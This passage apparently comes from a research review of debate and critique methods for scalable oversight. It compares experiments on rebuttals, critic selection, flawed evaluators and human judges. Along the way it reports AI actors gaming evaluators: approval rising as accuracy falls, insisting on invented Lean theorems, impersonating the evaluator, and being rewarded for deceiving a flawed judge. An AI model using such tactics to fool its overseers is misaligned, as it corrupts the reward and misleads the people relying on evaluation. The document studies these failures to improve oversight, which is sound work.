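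The evaluator could not run the programs or the proof checker, so it had to judge from the text, and it had to answer in one word. The critic was told to argue that every solution was wrong and the actor to defend every solution, with neither allowed to concede.

### Two tasks improved and one got worse

When the actor was selected on approval alone, the programs got worse as approval rose. But the same selection improved accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points, so optimising against a weak evaluator does not always fail. Adding a critic lowered approval and raised accuracy on both the programs and the formal proofs.

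A rebuttal improved accuracy further on the programs and puzzles. On the formal proofs it did the opposite, raising approval while accuracy fell.

Arcadia Alignment does not explain the harm, but a possible reason is that the evaluator cannot check some of the actor's replies. If a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the actor can trace the program on that input, and the evaluator can follow the steps. But if a critic says that a Lean proof cites a theorem that does not exist, the actor can insist that it does, and an evaluator that doesn't know Lean's library well has no way to tell who is right.

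Suppose criticism lowers approval to 0.5 for a sound proof and 0.3 for a proof that uses an invented theorem. If confident replies then raise these scores to 0.7 and 0.8, selection favours the invalid proof. Rebuttals help only if they raise approval more for good actions than for bad ones, and a bad action may have more approval to regain because the critique against it was true.

Extra rounds also give the models more text to work through the problem in. To control for this, the researchers let the actor's reasoning run as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. This improved its solutions on all three tasks. Critiques and rebuttals still gave better results on the programs and puzzles, but extra reasoning worked better on the formal proofs. A developer working on proofs with a fixed budget would therefore do better to use it for the actor's own reasoning.

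Giving the weaker model, the evaluator, more time to reason helped less than giving it arguments from the stronger model. On the programs, the researchers let the evaluator think before voting and averaged eight votes. Accuracy rose when the actor had no critic, but barely changed when there was a critic and a rebuttal.

### Choosing the harshest critiques added little

The researchers also compared ordinary critiques with the most damaging critique chosen from several. On average, choosing critiques this way made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the tasks, and neither did choosing the best rebuttals.

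The results varied between questions, which the average doesn't show. Harsher critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, because a critique was most damaging when it included a numerical counterexample. They made the results worse on another question, which asked for a program to find the cheapest mix of two machines that would reach a given output. The program narrowed its search by comparing the costs of two mixes and discarding part of the range, which is safe only if the cost falls steadily to a minimum and then rises.

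The critic correctly said that the cost changes in steps, so the search could discard the best mix. But the critic then tried two examples and concluded that the program handled both correctly. It missed a short counterexample in which the first machine makes 5 units and costs 10, the second makes 1 unit and costs 3, and the target is 14 units. Three of the first machine cost 30, but the program discards that option and returns 32. The evaluator could easily have checked this if the critic had found it.

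The ordinary critic in this comparison was also stronger than it sounds, because without selection a solution's score was its average approval over all 50 critiques. If approval varies between critiques with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 50 has a standard error of less than 0.03. According to a follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post, averaging by itself helped a lot, and choosing harsher critiques added a noticeable benefit only on the programs with rebuttals. So a developer who can run several critiques per action may gain more by averaging their scores than by using only the lowest.

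The null result is also uncertain. Stronger selection uses fewer critiques from the pool, so the estimates are noisier. With a rebuttal, harsher critiques seemed to help slightly on the programs, but the confidence interval was also consistent with no effect. The actor was often already close to its maximum accuracy, so a better critic had little room to improve it.

### What selection leaves out

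Arcadia Alignment regards success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. It argues that selection is a reasonable stand-in for training because approval rose by more than 20 percentage points, far more than in one training step, and because in some settings accuracy fell while approval rose, as happens in reward hacking.

But selection is much weaker than training. The best of ten draws from a pool of 50 critiques is the harshest in the pool only 18% of the time. A trained critic, by contrast, can learn tactics that the original model would almost never produce, such as the back-stab strategy seen by Wells and colleagues. Selection also treats each question separately, so it cannot reveal a trick that spreads from one question to all the others, as the actor's impersonation of the evaluator did in the training runs of Kenton and colleagues.

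The researchers turned off Sonnet's reasoning to save money, which may have weakened the critic. The critic often raised and withdrew several objections before reaching a real flaw, and by then the evaluator had reason to distrust it. Even with reasoning off, the models' side of the tree cost about $500 per question. Each extra round multiplies the number of calls, so deeper debates would cost far more.

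The researchers also used few questions, and chose ones that Sonnet answered correctly at most 60% of the time. The general pattern held on 30 questions picked at random from those Sonnet sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

### A test of whether honesty pays

An evaluator's accuracy can be a misleading measure of a method. Suppose an evaluator believes whatever an AI tells it. If the AI usually chooses to argue for the right answer, the evaluator will usually be right, but a lie would earn just as much reward. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, instead measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth:

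agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).

The first term uses the probability that the evaluator assigns to the true answer when the AI argues for it, and the second uses the probability for the false answer when the AI argues for that instead. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between the terms is about 0.29. If they are equal, the AI gains nothing by being honest.

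The researchers applied the measure to 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as evaluator and stronger models as debaters, some of which had a calculator. Debate rewarded honesty more than any other method they tested. Doubling the turns from two to four had no significant effect, and neither did having the debaters speak at the same time. The researchers note that in theory longer debates help only on harder problems, so these questions may have been too easy to show a benefit.

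Honesty was rewarded less when the evaluator could question a single AI defending its answer than when the evaluator read one argument or judged alone. The longer exchange seems to have given the AI more opportunities to manipulate the evaluator.

### Evaluators with built-in flaws

Further rounds can help only with mistakes that an argument can correct. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* separates different kinds of mistake using a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The actor gives a one-word clue, and a program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it picks one of four bad words. The true score is how many of the six good words the program picked before that.

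The evaluators were programs with deliberate flaws. A negligent evaluator ignored two of the bad words. A biased one included all of them but halved the similarity of two, so it underestimated their danger. In the critique condition, the actor named the words its clue was aimed at, and a trained critic could claim that the program would pick a certain bad word before one of them. The evaluator only had to check those claims.

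In some runs, the researchers also rewarded the actor for fooling the flawed evaluator, to see whether the method would withstand a model that tried to exploit it. The table shows the true score without and with this extra reward.

| Evaluator's flaw | No help | Actor names its target words | Critic added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 2.76 → 2.38 | 2.60 → 2.40 |

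The critic made up for the evaluator's negligence by pointing to words the evaluator would have ignored. It did not correct the evaluator's bias, because the evaluator applied the same bias to every claim it checked. Another round would not have helped, since the evaluator would have repeated the same faulty comparison.

Critiques look safer in this game than they would in most real tasks. A commenter on the study pointed out that the critic cannot make too strong a case, because its best move is to name the bad word that actually limits the score. Also, only the actor received the extra reward for deception. The game therefore tests whether critiques fix an evaluator's oversights, but not whether a critic can turn the evaluator against good actions. The researchers saw no use for longer debates in the game, because one comparison settles each claim.

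### Longer exchanges with people

There is little direct evidence on how many rounds help human evaluators. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed conversations in which people used a chatbot to answer factual questions. People who got the right answer sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. This does not support the idea that more discussion is better, but it also does not show that the extra messages caused mistakes, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations.

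In a further experiment, 106 people saw an AI's answers to difficult questions and could check the answers online. Half also received AI-written questions to guide their research. The guidance did not help overall, and people in both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Carro and colleagues held the number of rounds fixed and changed who took part. Three rounds of debate improved people's accuracy, but three rounds with a single AI barely changed it, from 51% to 49%. Combining several people's verdicts on a debate in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, a larger gain than debate gave individuals. With AI evaluators, no way of combining verdicts significantly improved accuracy. When the AI or human evaluation is the bottleneck, adding independent human verdicts may be a better use of effort than adding rounds.

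### Why the results on rebuttals differ

| Experiment | Evaluator | Were the players under pressure to win? | Effect of going beyond one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker model that could reason | No | No measurable change in verdicts |
| Sudhir and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | No | No significant effect |
| Arcadia Alignment, programs and puzzles | Weaker model, one-word answer | Selected for approval | Actor more accurate |
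| Arcadia Alignment, formal proofs | Weaker model, one-word answer | Selected for approval | Actor less accurate |
| Kenton and colleagues, standard evaluator | Weaker model that could reason | Trained | No advantage in preliminary tests |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened evaluator | No private reasoning, under 50 words | Trained | Actor more accurate |
| Wells and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Trained | Verdicts deteriorated |

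The evaluator's strength explains part of this. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, only the weakened evaluator benefited from a rebuttal. But weak evaluators do not always benefit. The least capable ones tested by Elasky and colleagues gained nothing from later speeches, and on formal proofs the rebuttal misled an evaluator that could not check it. A rebuttal seems most useful to an evaluator that makes mistakes on its own but can follow a correction.

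Pressure to win affects whether rebuttals help, because it leads critics to make errors that a rebuttal can correct. The critics tested by Elasky and colleagues were free to agree and rarely invented objections to correct solutions, so an honest actor had little to rebut. A critic trained to lower approval also attacks good solutions, and a rebuttal can then keep them from being wrongly rejected. Arcadia Alignment's critic was not trained, but it was told to attack every solution, which had a similar effect. This may be why rebuttals helped on the programs and puzzles even when the harshest critiques were not selected.

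The experiments also differed in who spoke last. The actor had the last word in those by Arcadia Alignment and by Kenton and colleagues. The critic had it in those by Wells and colleagues, where the extra round let the critic make an accusation that the actor could not answer. Adding a round can therefore either protect good actions from false critiques or give the critic another attack, depending on who speaks last.

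These explanations fit the results, but the experiments also used different models, tasks and instructions, which makes them hard to compare. Arcadia Alignment varied the evaluator, the strength of selection and the number of rounds in one study but did not train the players. A developer could test a planned format on tasks with known answers by measuring how much a rebuttal raises approval of good actions and of bad ones. The developer would have to repeat the measurement during training, because rebuttals may mostly correct false objections at first but later persuade the evaluator to dismiss true ones.
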